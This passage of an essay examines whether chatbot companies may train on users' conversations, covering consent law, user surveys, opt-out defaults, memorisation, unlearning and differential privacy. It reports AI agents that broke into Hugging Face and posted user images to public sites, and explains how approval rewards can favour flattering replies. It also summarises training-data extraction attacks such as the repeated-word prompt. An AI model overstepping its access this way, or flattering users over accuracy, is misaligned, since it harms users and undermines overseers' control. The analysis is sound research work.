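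Scatter Lab argued that users had agreed, because its privacy policy mentioned developing new services and they had accepted the policy by logging in. In April 2021 the Personal Information Protection Commission rejected this argument, reasoning that people who wanted to know whether a partner loved them could not reasonably have expected the company to build a chatbot out of the messages. The regulator fined Scatter Lab about 103 million won, then a little over $90,000, partly because it had not removed names, phone numbers and addresses.

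An American company could point to similar wording in its privacy policy and have a respectable defence. The Korean case differs from training on chatbot conversations because Scatter Lab used the messages for a completely different product, whereas someone who uses a chatbot may well expect the company to improve it. But two people wrote the messages in each conversation, and the one who hadn't uploaded them was in much the same position as the daughter's mother.

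### Where the law asks less than medical ethics

Under the GDPR, a company that could easily ask every user for consent may still choose legitimate interests as its legal basis. A review board deciding whether to waive consent under the Common Rule would consider whether the researchers could practicably do the study without the waiver, whereas the GDPR's necessity test is about whether the company needs the data. A company can fail the Common Rule test but pass the GDPR one simply because refusals would leave it with fewer chats.

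The company also carries out the balancing test itself and has to document its reasoning. A regulator may later disagree, but no independent committee has to approve the training before it begins. The Italian case took three years and ended without a ruling on the legal ground. In the United States, a company usually doesn't need to do a balancing test, and a notice that few people read can be enough.

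Data protection law can reasonably be more permissive than the rules for medical research because it has to cover every business that handles a customer's name, however trivial the use. The medical rules are not always stricter, since they also allow researchers to reuse de-identified records without asking. The European rules on health data may even protect the mother better than the Common Rule would, because they apply to private companies, while the Common Rule generally covers only federally supported research.

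The largest gap is therefore in conversations that are private but don't fall into a legally protected category. If the daughter had written about her debts, or her fear of being a bad parent, no special European prohibition would apply. A company could train on the chat by default if it passed the balancing test and let her object. A researcher who wanted to study the same chat in identifiable form would normally have to ask her first.

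## Do users know about the training, and does the default decide for them?

The European balancing test depends partly on what users reasonably expect, and Faden and Beauchamp's account of consent depends on what users understand. Several surveys suggest that few people know much about the settings, but they differ on how many people know about the training itself and how many mind it.

### What users know

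Most regular chatbot users in Britain seem to have heard that companies train on chats. For *Hoovered up as a data point* (2025), Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues questioned 211 UK adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and didn't mention privacy beforehand, to avoid attracting people who already worried about it. About 76% had heard of companies using chats to train their models. Only 29% knew they could opt out, and 7% (15 people) had done so.

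The 76% probably overstates how many understood what training is. When Malki and colleagues tested the questionnaire on a few people, some didn't know what training a model meant, so the final version began with a definition. The researchers suspect many participants were thinking vaguely of companies using data to improve an app.

Participants were also unsure what opting out does. The researchers showed them a mock settings screen and asked what would happen if they turned training off. Just over half (54%) correctly said that the company would stop using their data but the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36% thought the company would remove what the model had learned from them, and 10% thought it would go on training on their chats regardless. Similarly, 43% thought that if they deleted their chat history, the model would lose what it had learned from it within days.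 Someone who believes this might leave training on, thinking she can undo it later.

Awareness was lower in DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026), which covered 1,944 American adults from an online panel in June 2026. It found that 53% didn't know, or weren't sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and used the same article to promote its own chatbot service, Duck.ai, but it set quotas for age, gender and region, which makes the sample more credible. However, the article describes the result once as ignorance of training by default and once as ignorance of training at all. These are different, because a person could easily know that companies train on chats without knowing that they do so by default.

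The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because the American sample included people who don't use AI, while everyone in the British one used a chatbot regularly.

Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026), in *From Awareness to Practice*, asked 267 American chatbot users about privacy more generally. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), participants averaged 2.30 on feeling well informed about how chatbots handle data and 2.38 on reviewing chatbots' privacy policies or terms. The researchers found participants through social media and friends, and the sample was younger and better educated than the American public. One would expect such people to know more than average, so the public's scores may be even lower.

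About 41% of these participants said they were likely to review or adjust their privacy settings after using a chatbot. They may have overestimated this, since only 7% of the British sample had opted out of training, although the questions and countries differ. People may also exaggerate what they have already done. Nearly a quarter of the British participants said they had read a chatbot's privacy policy, but Malki and colleagues cite another UK study in which fewer than 1% of people clicked on such policies.

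Even when a company tells users directly about training, many may not remember it. After Meta announced that it would train on Europeans' public posts, the campaign group noyb (2025) commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany. Only 40% of Instagram users remembered the notification in the app, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. About 27% had not heard of the plan from any source, despite wide press coverage. noyb, which was considering a class action against Meta, blames the company for hiding the notices. The survey can't establish this, because people also forget notices they have seen. But it suggests that a company can't assume users know something because it once sent them a message.

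### Contextual integrity

People can know about a practice without finding it acceptable. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a way to study acceptability. On her view, people lose privacy when information about them flows in a way that breaks the norms of the setting it came from, not whenever someone else learns something about them. A description of a flow must specify the kind of information, whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, and the terms on which it passes (the "transmission principle").

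The hospital sent the mother a letter with her diagnosis, and she let her daughter read it because she is family. The daughter then gave it to a chatbot for an explanation. If the company passes the chat to a contractor and trains on it, the mother's information goes to a new recipient under new terms. The mother could object to this without regretting that she showed her daughter the letter, and without having to prove that the new use harmed her.

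The theory is harder to apply when a setting is too new to have settled norms. A company might say that people now expect software to learn from its users, and nobody can refute that without evidence of what people expect.

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, tried to find out what norms people hold. They gave 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which someone had shared the participant's ChatGPT conversations. Software filled in seven details at random:

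- who received the chats, such as a hospital, an insurer or a big technology company
- whether the recipient was in the United States, the European Union or China
- the purpose, such as training future AI models, personalising advertising or fighting terrorism
- which conversations the recipient got
- whether the user had known or consented
- whether the chats were anonymous
- whether they still contained personally identifying information

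Participants rated how appropriate each use was and how much it would concern them, giving 9,000 judgments on each scale. The details varied independently, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately.

Consent, anonymity and the removal of personal details all affected the ratings. The recipient, purpose, content and location had no detectable effect, so average ratings did not clearly differ between a hospital and a technology company, or between research and advertising.

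This fits poorly with contextual integrity, which predicts that the recipient matters a great deal. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to sharing their chats no matter who receives them, or that the experiment's categories were not the ones people care about. The format may also have contributed, because someone who reads thirty nearly identical paragraphs may start looking for the phrases that most obviously separate good practice from bad, such as "you consented".

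The scenarios also describe passing chats to someone else, whereas a company that trains its own model keeps them mostly in-house. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people want companies to ask permission and de-identify chats than that people don't care how their chats are used. De-identification seems to make people more comfortable, which helps companies that do it well. But participants also cared about consent, so de-identifying chats doesn't seem to fully replace asking.

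### Why people share what they call sensitive

In the same study, 82% of participants rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Yet 47% said they discussed health with ChatGPT, 35% discussed their finances and 13% sought legal guidance. Researchers call this kind of mismatch the privacy paradox. One explanation is that people can express worry in a survey without giving anything up, and that what they do is a better guide to what they want.

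This is partly right. People tend to say yes when asked whether they value privacy, and the surveys can't show how much convenience they would give up for it. Tran and colleagues did attach a price to one question, though it was also hypothetical. On average, participants said they would not give a chatbot access to their search history, email or devices, even in return for a subscription worth $200 a month.

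However, people's actions reveal a preference only about the choice they faced. By uploading the letter, the daughter showed that she was willing to tell a chatbot about her mother's cancer to get an explanation. She would have received the same explanation with training switched off, so her upload doesn't show that she accepts training. Contextual integrity also treats getting an answer and supplying training data as separate information flows.

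Some people may also share freely because they have given up. One participant in Malki and colleagues' study thought that avoiding chatbots was no protection, since "you're still hoovered up as a data point". Such resignation can look like indifference. It was a minority view, though, with 14 of the 151 people who gave usable answers to the open questions expressing cynicism or distrust towards the companies.

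A better test of preferences would be whether people refuse training when they know about it and lose nothing by refusing. ChatGPT's switch for turning off training comes close to meeting these conditions, but OpenAI turns training on by default.

### Anthropic's pop-up

When Anthropic moved to an opt-out default in 2025, existing users saw a pop-up headed "Updates to Consumer Terms and Policies" with a large black "Accept" button. A line in smaller print below the button was about allowing Anthropic to train on the user's chats and coding sessions, and the small switch beside it was already on. A faint "Not now" button let users put off the decision until the deadline. *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*, a news report from the time, predicted that many users would press "Accept" without touching the switch or reading the text.

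Anthropic told users that they were "always in control" of the setting. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* called the pop-up a dark pattern, a design that manipulates people into a choice, and argued that it clearly failed the GDPR's standard for consent. That argument matters only if Anthropic was relying on consent. TechCrunch's *Anthropic users face a new choice* also raised the concern that people would agree without noticing what had changed. By contrast, BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* described opting out as "very easy", since a user only had to flip the switch before pressing "Accept".

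BGR is right about users who have read the screen and decided. The critics are worried about users who haven't, for whom it doesn't matter how easy the switch is to flip.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many people left the switch on. The company could settle much of the argument by publishing the share who turned it off, or by testing the screen against one with nothing preselected.

### What experiments on defaults have found

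Most of the experimental evidence comes from cookie banners, which spread across European websites after the GDPR took effect. In an early set of field experiments, reported in *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz and colleagues varied the position, wording and choices of the notices that more than 80,000 visitors saw on a German website. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) summarises the field research as showing that preselected options, nudging and a notice's position all change how people respond.

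Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, used a browser extension to show people randomly chosen cookie banner designs as they browsed the web. When a banner presented the options plainly, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. When the researchers put some options behind extra clicks, people more often chose the ones that were easier to reach. Many closed the banner without choosing anything, so the default applied, and a survey found considerable confusion about what the default was.

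Farronato and colleagues then estimated that, if every website had to ask separately, consumers would be best off with a banner that shows all the options clearly and treats no response as acceptance. An AI company could cite this in favour of its own default, and the argument is serious because the researchers measured benefits to consumers, not to websites.

The evidence from cookie banners doesn't transfer easily to chatbots. People accepted cookies most of the time when shown a plain banner, but no comparable experiment has shown that they would accept training on their chats. Cookie banners also waste people's time because they appear on site after site. Farronato and colleagues found that letting people decide once, in the browser, would help far more than improving the banners. A chatbot company needs to ask only once per account, so not asking would save users less time.

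A default can also produce refusals. Website owners can tell AI companies not to train on their pages by publishing a signal, and web-hosting and shop platforms often set it for their customers. Lawenda collected these signals from about 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. The signal appeared on 60% to 95% of a platform's sites when the platform turned it on by default, but on at most 2.1% when owners had to turn it on themselves.

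This evidence comes from websites rather than chats, and the sites weren't randomly assigned to platforms, so differences between the platforms' customers could explain some of the gap. But it seems unlikely that nearly all shop owners on one platform object to AI training while hardly any on another do. Lawenda calls the result "delegated consent", a signal that the platform sets on its users' behalf. If an AI company treats an unchanged setting as agreement, then to be consistent it would also have to treat these unchanged refusals as sincere objections.

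### How many people opt out?

No major chatbot company appears to have published its opt-out rate. *Download data and methodology* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatGPT usage data that exclude users who have opted out of training, so OpenAI must be able to calculate its rate. The exclusion respects those users' choice, but it also means the published data don't show how they use ChatGPT.

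The remaining figure, Malki and colleagues' 7%, is based on 15 people who said they had opted out. Sampling error alone means the true rate among similar users could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%. The researchers also found that people who used several chatbots, or used them for work, were more likely to have opted out. With only 15 cases, those patterns could easily disappear in a larger survey.

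By the same figures, roughly three-quarters of the other 196 participants, who had left training on, didn't know that an opt-out existed, so they could not have been making a decision about it. That is about 150 people, assuming that everyone who had opted out also said they knew about the option. The remaining 46 or so knew they could opt out and hadn't. The paper describes this last group both as "three-quarters" of the 61 who knew and as 41 people, which don't match, but the difference has little effect on the overall result.

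### Perhaps they don't mind

A defender of the default could point out that those 46 people knew about the switch and left it on, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation. Malki and colleagues also found that 74% of participants were only slightly or not at all concerned about companies training on chats. Training worried people least of the ten scenarios in the survey, which included data breaches and police access. The share who were quite or very concerned (9%) is close to the share who had opted out (7%), although they may not be the same people.

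This is fairly good evidence that the default suits many users, but it is weaker than it looks because people's concern depended heavily on how much of the process the question described.

| Scenario in Malki and colleagues' survey | Had heard of it | Quite or very concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The company uses chats to train and improve its models | 76% | 9% |
| The company's staff read a user's chats | 40% | 25% |
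| Information stays in the model after the user deletes the original | 52% | 30% |
| A skilled user makes the chatbot reveal other people's data and chats | 27% | 42% |

Training doesn't automatically lead to the other scenarios. Staff can read chats that the company never trains on, and a model may learn from a chat without revealing it. But preparing training data often involves reviewers reading chats, and the last two scenarios are the main privacy risks of using that data. Someone who says she doesn't mind training, but has never heard that a stranger may read her chat, has given an opinion about only part of what the company does.

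DuckDuckGo's respondents were much less relaxed, with 58% uncomfortable about companies training on their conversations. Part of the difference may come from the country, the year or the inclusion of people who don't use AI. The surrounding questions may also matter. The American survey asked about subpoenas and lawsuits too, which could make training seem more threatening, while the British one presented it alongside a chatbot that tricks someone into revealing bank details, which could make it seem mild. In noyb's survey, only 7% of Meta users in Germany wanted the company to train on their data, but some of the rest may have been indifferent rather than opposed.

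The share of users who mind could therefore be a small minority or a majority. If it is small, the default matches what most people want, which counts in its favour as a policy. It still wouldn't mean that those people had given permission, for the reason Simmons gives about asking what people would have said. And the company couldn't tell them apart from the users who mind but have never found the switch.

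An opt-in default would leave out many people willing to share their conversations if chatbot users behaved at all like Lawenda's website owners. To learn what users want, a company would have to make them choose with neither answer preselected. Anthropic's pop-up already required a response and would have needed only a small change to do this.

Even a clear answer might not apply to every chat. Malki and colleagues asked about "a user's chat history" in general, and most people's histories are full of emails and recipes. The daughter might be happy for a company to train on those but object to it using the letter, and the switch gives her only one setting for both.

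## What can happen to people whose chats are used, and can it be undone?

To give meaningful consent, the daughter would need to know what might happen to the letter and how likely each outcome was. A stranger might read it, or a model might memorise part of it and repeat it to someone else. She would also need to know how much of this she could undo if she changed her mind.

### Human reviewers

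In August 2025 Business Insider reported that contractors who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbot could identify some users. According to *Meta AI Chatbot Training Exposes User Data to Contractors*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, they saw names, contact details and explicit photos. Meta said it had safeguards. The reports rely on what contractors told journalists, so they are good evidence that reviewers saw such details, but not of how often they did.

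No major chatbot company appears to publish the share of chats that people read. The closest figure comes from Google, which said that reviewers listened to about 0.2% of recordings from its voice assistant. Google said this after a contractor gave the Belgian broadcaster VRT more than a thousand Google Assistant recordings in 2019. VRT's journalists heard addresses in some of them and tracked down the speakers.

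If chatbot companies picked chats at random and at the same rate, reviewers would read one in 500, and someone with 500 chats would probably have had at least one read. But companies may not pick at random, since a chat in which the user complains about the first answer, as the daughter did, is more useful to a reviewer than one that went smoothly.

Even if a user turns off training, a person may still read their chats. OpenAI says in *Transparency & content moderation* that it uses human review as well as automated tools to monitor activity on its services.

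### Memorisation and extraction

A model has memorised a text if its weights store the text in some form. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce it. Cooper (2026) explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that researchers usually measure memorisation through extraction, although a model can memorise text that nobody manages to extract. The output must match enough of the original text to rule out coincidence, usually at least 50 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), or about 37 words.

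In an early demonstration in 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted more than 600 memorised passages from OpenAI's GPT-2, a model that is now obsolete. One passage contained a person's name, address, email and phone number, and some passages had appeared in only one training document. ChatGPT was harder to attack because it answers questions instead of continuing whatever text it receives, and because OpenAI had trained it to refuse some requests. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) describes how researchers got around this by asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began to output training data, and they recovered more than ten thousand passages for about $200.

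More recently, Cooper and colleagues extracted nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) also reports recovering book text from commercial models, and shows that prompting GPT-4.1 differently could greatly change how much text came out. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that a model has memorised nothing. But these results may not apply to the daughter's letter, because she uploaded it once, while a famous novel appears in training data many times, in full and in quotations.

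This difference also makes overall rates misleading. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences, but notes that these are averages for particular models, datasets and methods. These averages don't show how likely a model is to memorise a particular hospital letter.

The most useful experiment for estimating those odds is by Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They put email addresses and phone numbers into training data between one and fifty times each, then trained four small models on it. They gave each model the words that came just before an address or number in the data and checked whether it supplied that address or number.

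The models almost never produced a value that had appeared only once. After ten appearances, Llama-3.2-1B produced 64% of the values and Gemma-2-2B produced 88%. Gemma-3-1B stayed near zero after ten appearances but reached 62% after fifty. To check that repetition was the cause, the researchers retested one model with the same 50 values at each number of appearances. It produced none of them after one appearance, 36% after five and 90% after ten.

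This is reassuring about the letter, but less so about a phone number in an email signature. Someone who pastes her emails into a chatbot to improve the wording may supply her number dozens of times. Removing duplicate documents wouldn't necessarily eliminate the repeated number, because each email is different.

The experiment could understate the risk for a large commercial model, since larger models tend to memorise more. It could also overstate the risk from ordinary users, who wouldn't know the exact words before the phone number. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared deliberate attacks with ordinary sentences in three models whose training data is public. When given the opening of a training document, the models copied at least 50 tokens in 14 to 52 of every 10,000 outputs. With ordinary sentences, they did so in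 at most 3 of every 10,000. They copied much more with no prompt, but most of that was software licences, code and templates.

Most of the training data in that study was public documents. Chats are more likely to enter at a later stage, called post-training, when a developer turns a general text predictor into an assistant. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted open models with only the marker that starts a user's turn, and the models produced questions and answers very close to ones from post-training. The researchers counted passages as matches if they had nearly the same meaning, even if some numbers differed. That test makes sense for a developer worried that a rival could copy its training data, but it is too loose for measuring privacy risk, because a phone number with two wrong digits doesn't expose its owner. The attack also requires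 control over the chat format, which commercial services don't normally give users.

In *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026), researchers tried to extract training data from models trained on conversations for specific tasks. Without hints, at best 67% of the individual values they extracted, such as phone numbers, were real, as were at best 26% of the complete records of what a user had asked for. When the researchers already had part of a record, these figures rose to 100% and just over 70%. The percentages are the share of extracted items that were real, not the share of the training data that was recovered.

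The risk also depends on how the company uses a chat. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) found that a model was unlikely to memorise examples used only to train its reward model. Memorisation was more likely when the model learned directly from people's preferences, without a reward model. The experiment used computer code, so the result may not hold for conversations. If it does, using the daughter's "no, I mean" to train a reward model is safer than training a model to imitate the letter.

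If a detail appears in only one chat, the chance that a stranger extracts it from the model is probably very small. The chance is higher for details that someone repeats across many chats. Nobody outside the companies has measured either risk in a commercial model trained on real user conversations.

### What remains after the names are gone

If the company masks the mother's phone number before training, the model can't learn it from the letter. Good filters therefore prevent much of the harm from extraction, but they don't make a chat anonymous.

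The filter OpenAI has released for detecting personal details finds about 98% of those in a standard benchmark. At that rate, if a million chats each contained five such details, it would miss about 100,000 details. On a more specialised benchmark, its combined score for catching details and avoiding false alarms rose from 54% to 96% with extra training. OpenAI uses its own specially trained version, which may perform better than the public one.

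OpenAI (2026) warns that its filter can miss uncommon names, initials and names that follow regional conventions, so some groups of people may get less protection than others. The company advises extra caution with medical text and says the filter doesn't guarantee anonymity. It designed the filter to leave in details that aren't strongly linked to a person, but several such details together may identify someone.

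People can be identified from what they type even after their names are removed. In 2006, AOL released about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 people, with numbers in place of their names. New York Times reporters identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, by combining clues from her searches for local businesses, relatives with her surname and various ailments. A long chat about a sick relative can contain as many clues, and the user often explains how they are connected.

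Language models have since made this kind of detective work easy. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues asked language models to guess personal details such as location, income and sex from Reddit users' posts. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and today's models are much stronger. Someone's city and income are easier to guess than their name, but knowing them narrows the search considerably.

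### People who never used the chatbot

The daughter revealed her mother's diagnosis to the company because she wanted help, and people often share information about others this way. In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues examined chats from a public collection and found personally identifiable information in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. People asking for a translation often paste in a letter or message that someone else wrote.

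Even an excellent consent screen would be shown only to the daughter. A third party like the mother has no notice to read, no setting to change and no chat to delete.

Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, published *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) on 4 December. The statement covers agents that users connect to their email or private messages. An agent is a program in which a model carries out a task over many steps. The regulator pointed out that the people who exchange messages with these users probably know nothing about the agent. Several companies dropped plans to train on data from such messages after the regulator told them it would breach the GDPR.

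Suppose the mother had sent her diagnosis to her daughter in a private message. If the daughter's agent fetched the message, the regulator's statement would rule out training on it. If the daughter copied the same words into a chatbot, the statement wouldn't clearly cover them. A user who pastes a message has at least chosen which one to share, whereas an agent may read a whole inbox. But the mother hasn't agreed to training in either case.

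### The September 2026 image incident

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted images from ChatGPT users on public image-hosting sites. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode*, reported that the company had found 53 instances of agents sending material from its internal training and testing systems to outside websites. This incident was the first publicly known case of OpenAI's agents mishandling user data.

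OpenAI found the 53 leaked user images during a review of its agents' behaviour that began after some agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. According to *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026), the leaks happened before OpenAI added safeguards in response to that breach. The sites hosting the images didn't list the links publicly, so a stranger was unlikely to come across them. OpenAI worked with the sites to remove most of the images, but some were still online when it announced the leak.

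OpenAI would not say when the agents posted the images or whether they showed real people. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) added that it was unclear whether the 53 cases meant 53 images or 53 users, who might each have uploaded several.

Before training, OpenAI removed account details and ran a version of its filter to strip out names, contact details and account numbers. Three people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that such data may still contain personal details. The filter OpenAI has released works only on text, so another program would have to extract the text from a photograph of a hospital letter before filtering, and hide the personal details in the picture afterwards.

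OpenAI said it could no longer link the images to accounts. If the daughter's photograph was among them, de-identification gave her some protection from whoever found it, but also prevented the company from warning her.

Mills wrote that the users "had not opted out" of training, while The Brussels Times reported that they "had agreed" to it. Mills's wording is safer, since most chatbot users in Malki and colleagues' British survey didn't know they could opt out.

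Even users who had willingly agreed to training had not agreed to this. OpenAI acknowledged that when it said, "This is not an appropriate use of this data." Their earlier permission for training still seems valid, because nobody consents to an accident, and a patient's consent to surgery likewise remains valid if the surgeon makes a mistake. But under the reasoning in *Canterbury*, people must hear about significant risks before they decide. OpenAI may not have foreseen this risk before the summer of 2026, but any company that lets agents with internet access work near user data should now foresee it and tell users about it.

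The risk to any one person was tiny, since hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT and OpenAI had found 53 instances. That number could rise, because the company expected its review to take months. The agents had sent out actual copies of the images, so the leak didn't depend on a model memorising them. Storing such copies for years gives this kind of accident more time to happen.

Some leaks have nothing to do with training. *Position* (2025), which argues that privacy involves more than memorisation, cites reports that Google had indexed ChatGPT conversations and that 370,000 Grok conversations had become searchable. The users had created links to share their chats, apparently without realising how public those links could become. Opting out of training would not have protected them, though it should have kept an image out of the data involved in the September incident.

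### Why deleting a chat does not change the model

If the daughter deletes her chat in time, the company can no longer show it to a reviewer, use it in a new training run or leak it by accident. But deleting it doesn't change a model already trained on it.

Training software adjusts the weights after each batch of examples, then starts the next batch from the new weights. The letter might contribute to one change out of many thousands. No group of weights holds only the letter, so the company has nothing to find and delete.

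The company couldn't simply reverse that one change either, even if it had recorded it, because every later change depended on the weights at that moment. Without the letter, the model would have been slightly different before the next batch, so that batch would have changed it in a slightly different way, and so on to the end of training.

A company can stop a model from repeating something it has learned. OpenAI's *Privacy Designed With Intelligence* says people can ask for verifiable personal data to be removed from the model's outputs. This may be all that someone with a leaked phone number needs, but it doesn't change the model's weights. Blocking a name can also affect other people who share it. In late 2024, ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write "David Mayer", a name many people have, and OpenAI explained that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

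### Unlearning and retraining

Unlearning is an attempt to change a model's weights so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data. A common method is to reverse the usual training updates on that data, which makes the model worse at predicting it, while training normally on other text so that the model doesn't forget everything else.

Current evidence suggests that these methods can stop a model from reciting a text but can't reliably remove the text's influence. Weijia Shi and colleagues tested eight of them in *MUSE* (2024), using news articles and Harry Potter books. Most reduced verbatim copying, but only one avoided serious privacy leakage. If a model becomes unusually bad at predicting a passage, that can reveal that someone tried to make it forget the passage. Many of the methods also made the model worse overall, and they worked poorly when removal requests came one after another,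 as a company with millions of users would have to expect.

Unlearned material can also come back. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues, in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), rounded the weights of models after unlearning. Developers often round weights to save memory. Before rounding, the models retained about 21% of the knowledge that unlearning was supposed to remove. After the strongest rounding, they retained 83%. The unlearning methods seem to have changed the weights so little that rounding undid much of the change. Newer methods may do better.

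Before the company can unlearn the daughter's chat, it has to identify which chat is hers, but it has cut the link to her account. She could send the letter again and ask the company to find similar text, though few people would want to resend a document they were trying to withdraw.

The only way to be sure a chat no longer affects a model is to retrain without it. The company has to go back to a version from before the model was trained on the chat and repeat every later step. If it used chats only in post-training, it could keep the expensive first stage, but otherwise it would have to start over. Stanford's AI Index put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at about $78 million, and no company would retrain a model for one person. A regulator can order a company to delete a model, but so far this has happened only in cases much more serious than a user changing their mind.

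Companies could instead collect withdrawals and apply them all when they train the next model, as Anthropic promises to do with the chats of people who opt out. The daughter's chat would then stop influencing new models, but older ones would still reflect it until the company retired them. If the company trains the next model on the old model's answers, though, some of what the old model learned from her chat could pass to the new one.

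Another approach is to plan for removal before training. *FlexOlmo* (2025), a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, trains separate parts of a model on different organisations' data, so that an organisation can later withdraw its part without retraining the rest. This suits a hospital or publisher with a large collection, but not individual users, because building a separate part for each person's chats would be impractical.

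### Differential privacy

Companies can't easily remove a chat's influence after training, but they could limit it in advance with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the result.

Let D be a set of chats and D′ the same set without one record. Let M be the training procedure, which must involve some randomness, and S any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

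Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller is stronger. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails, and developers usually make it tiny.

Suppose ε is 1 and the letter is a single record. Training on the letter can then multiply the probability of any result by at most e (about 2.7), ignoring δ. If a model trained without the letter had a one in a million chance of writing out the mother's phone number, a model trained with it would have a chance of at most about 2.7 in a million. Differential privacy doesn't hide what others could have guessed anyway. If the model trained without the letter could already name her illness correctly 10% of the time from general knowledge, the model trained with it could do so up to about 27% of the time.

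Differentially private training limits how much each example can change the model's weights, then adds random noise. The limit alone isn't enough. When Noor and colleagues tried it without noise, Llama-3.2-1B still produced every value that had appeared fifty times in the training data. With noise added and ε set to 5, none of the four models produced any of the values in the main test.

The noise also makes models worse. One task in the experiment was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. Gemma-2-2B was right 87% of the time with ordinary training and 74% with differential privacy. Llama-3.2-1B fell from 79% to 47%.

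Google protected its VaultGemma model from the start by training it with differential privacy. When Google released it in September 2025, it was the largest open model trained from scratch this way, but it was still small, with one billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights). Its ε is at most 2, which corresponds to a factor of about 7.4. Google's researchers gave it the openings of training documents and detected no memorisation. But they judged it roughly as capable as ordinary models from about five years earlier, so a company that trained its main chatbot this way would give up a great deal of capability.

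VaultGemma's guarantee also covers only the data in that first stage of training. When Noor and colleagues trained it further without that protection, it produced 46% of the new values that had appeared fifty times. A company that protected the data used to build its model, but not the chats it later trained the model on, would leave those chats exposed.

More importantly for consent, VaultGemma protects only one sequence of 1,024 tokens at a time, or roughly 750 words. The daughter may write about her mother's illness over several months and fill ten such sequences. With an ε of 1 for each, the limit for all ten together is a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. In the worst case, the one in a million chance could then in theory rise to about 2%. The actual risk may be far lower, since Noor and colleagues found no leaks even for values that appeared fifty times. But if a company promised her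 a factor of 2.7, that promise would cover only a single passage of her writing.

To protect the user, the company has to treat everything she wrote as one record and limit its total influence on the model. Google has done this for the small models that suggest the next word on its phone keyboard, as Zheng Xu and colleagues describe in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023). This is harder for a large chatbot, because the company has to add more noise to hide a person's whole history than to hide one passage. The company must also know during training which chats belong to the same person, so it can't remove every link between them beforehand.

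Even this would protect the daughter better than her mother. If the mother's sister and a friend also ask a chatbot about the diagnosis, each counts as a separate user, and the limit on what the model can learn about the mother weakens with every account that mentions her.

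## How does training on conversations change a model's behaviour?

Training on a chat can affect other people even if no model ever repeats a word of it. If a chatbot learns to get to the point from the daughter's reply, "no, I mean what does it say about *her*", the next person who uploads a hospital letter gets a clearer answer. If it learns from her thumbs-up on a reply that mainly comforted her, the next person may get comfort when he needs a warning. The outcome depends largely on what the company counts as a good reply.

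### How approval becomes a training target

A reward model usually learns from reviewers who pick the better of two replies, and it has to score both replies in a way that fits the choice. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula. If replies A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The predicted probability that a reviewer prefers one reply to another is the logistic function of the difference between the two replies' rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the reviewers' choices as probable as possible. When the company then trains the chatbot, replies with high rewards become more likely.

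Companies usually reward several things at once. Suppose the daughter asks whether her mother will need chemotherapy. An accurate reply explains that the letter makes it likely but that the specialist will decide. It scores 1.0 for quality and 0.2 for user approval. A flattering reply tells her that she is a wonderful daughter and that everything sounds hopeful. It scores 0.7 for quality and 0.9 for approval. (The scores are invented.) If the company adds approval with weight w, the totals are:

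- accurate reply: 1.0 + 0.2w
- flattering reply: 0.7 + 0.9w

The flattering reply wins once 0.7w is greater than 0.3, which means once w exceeds about 0.43.

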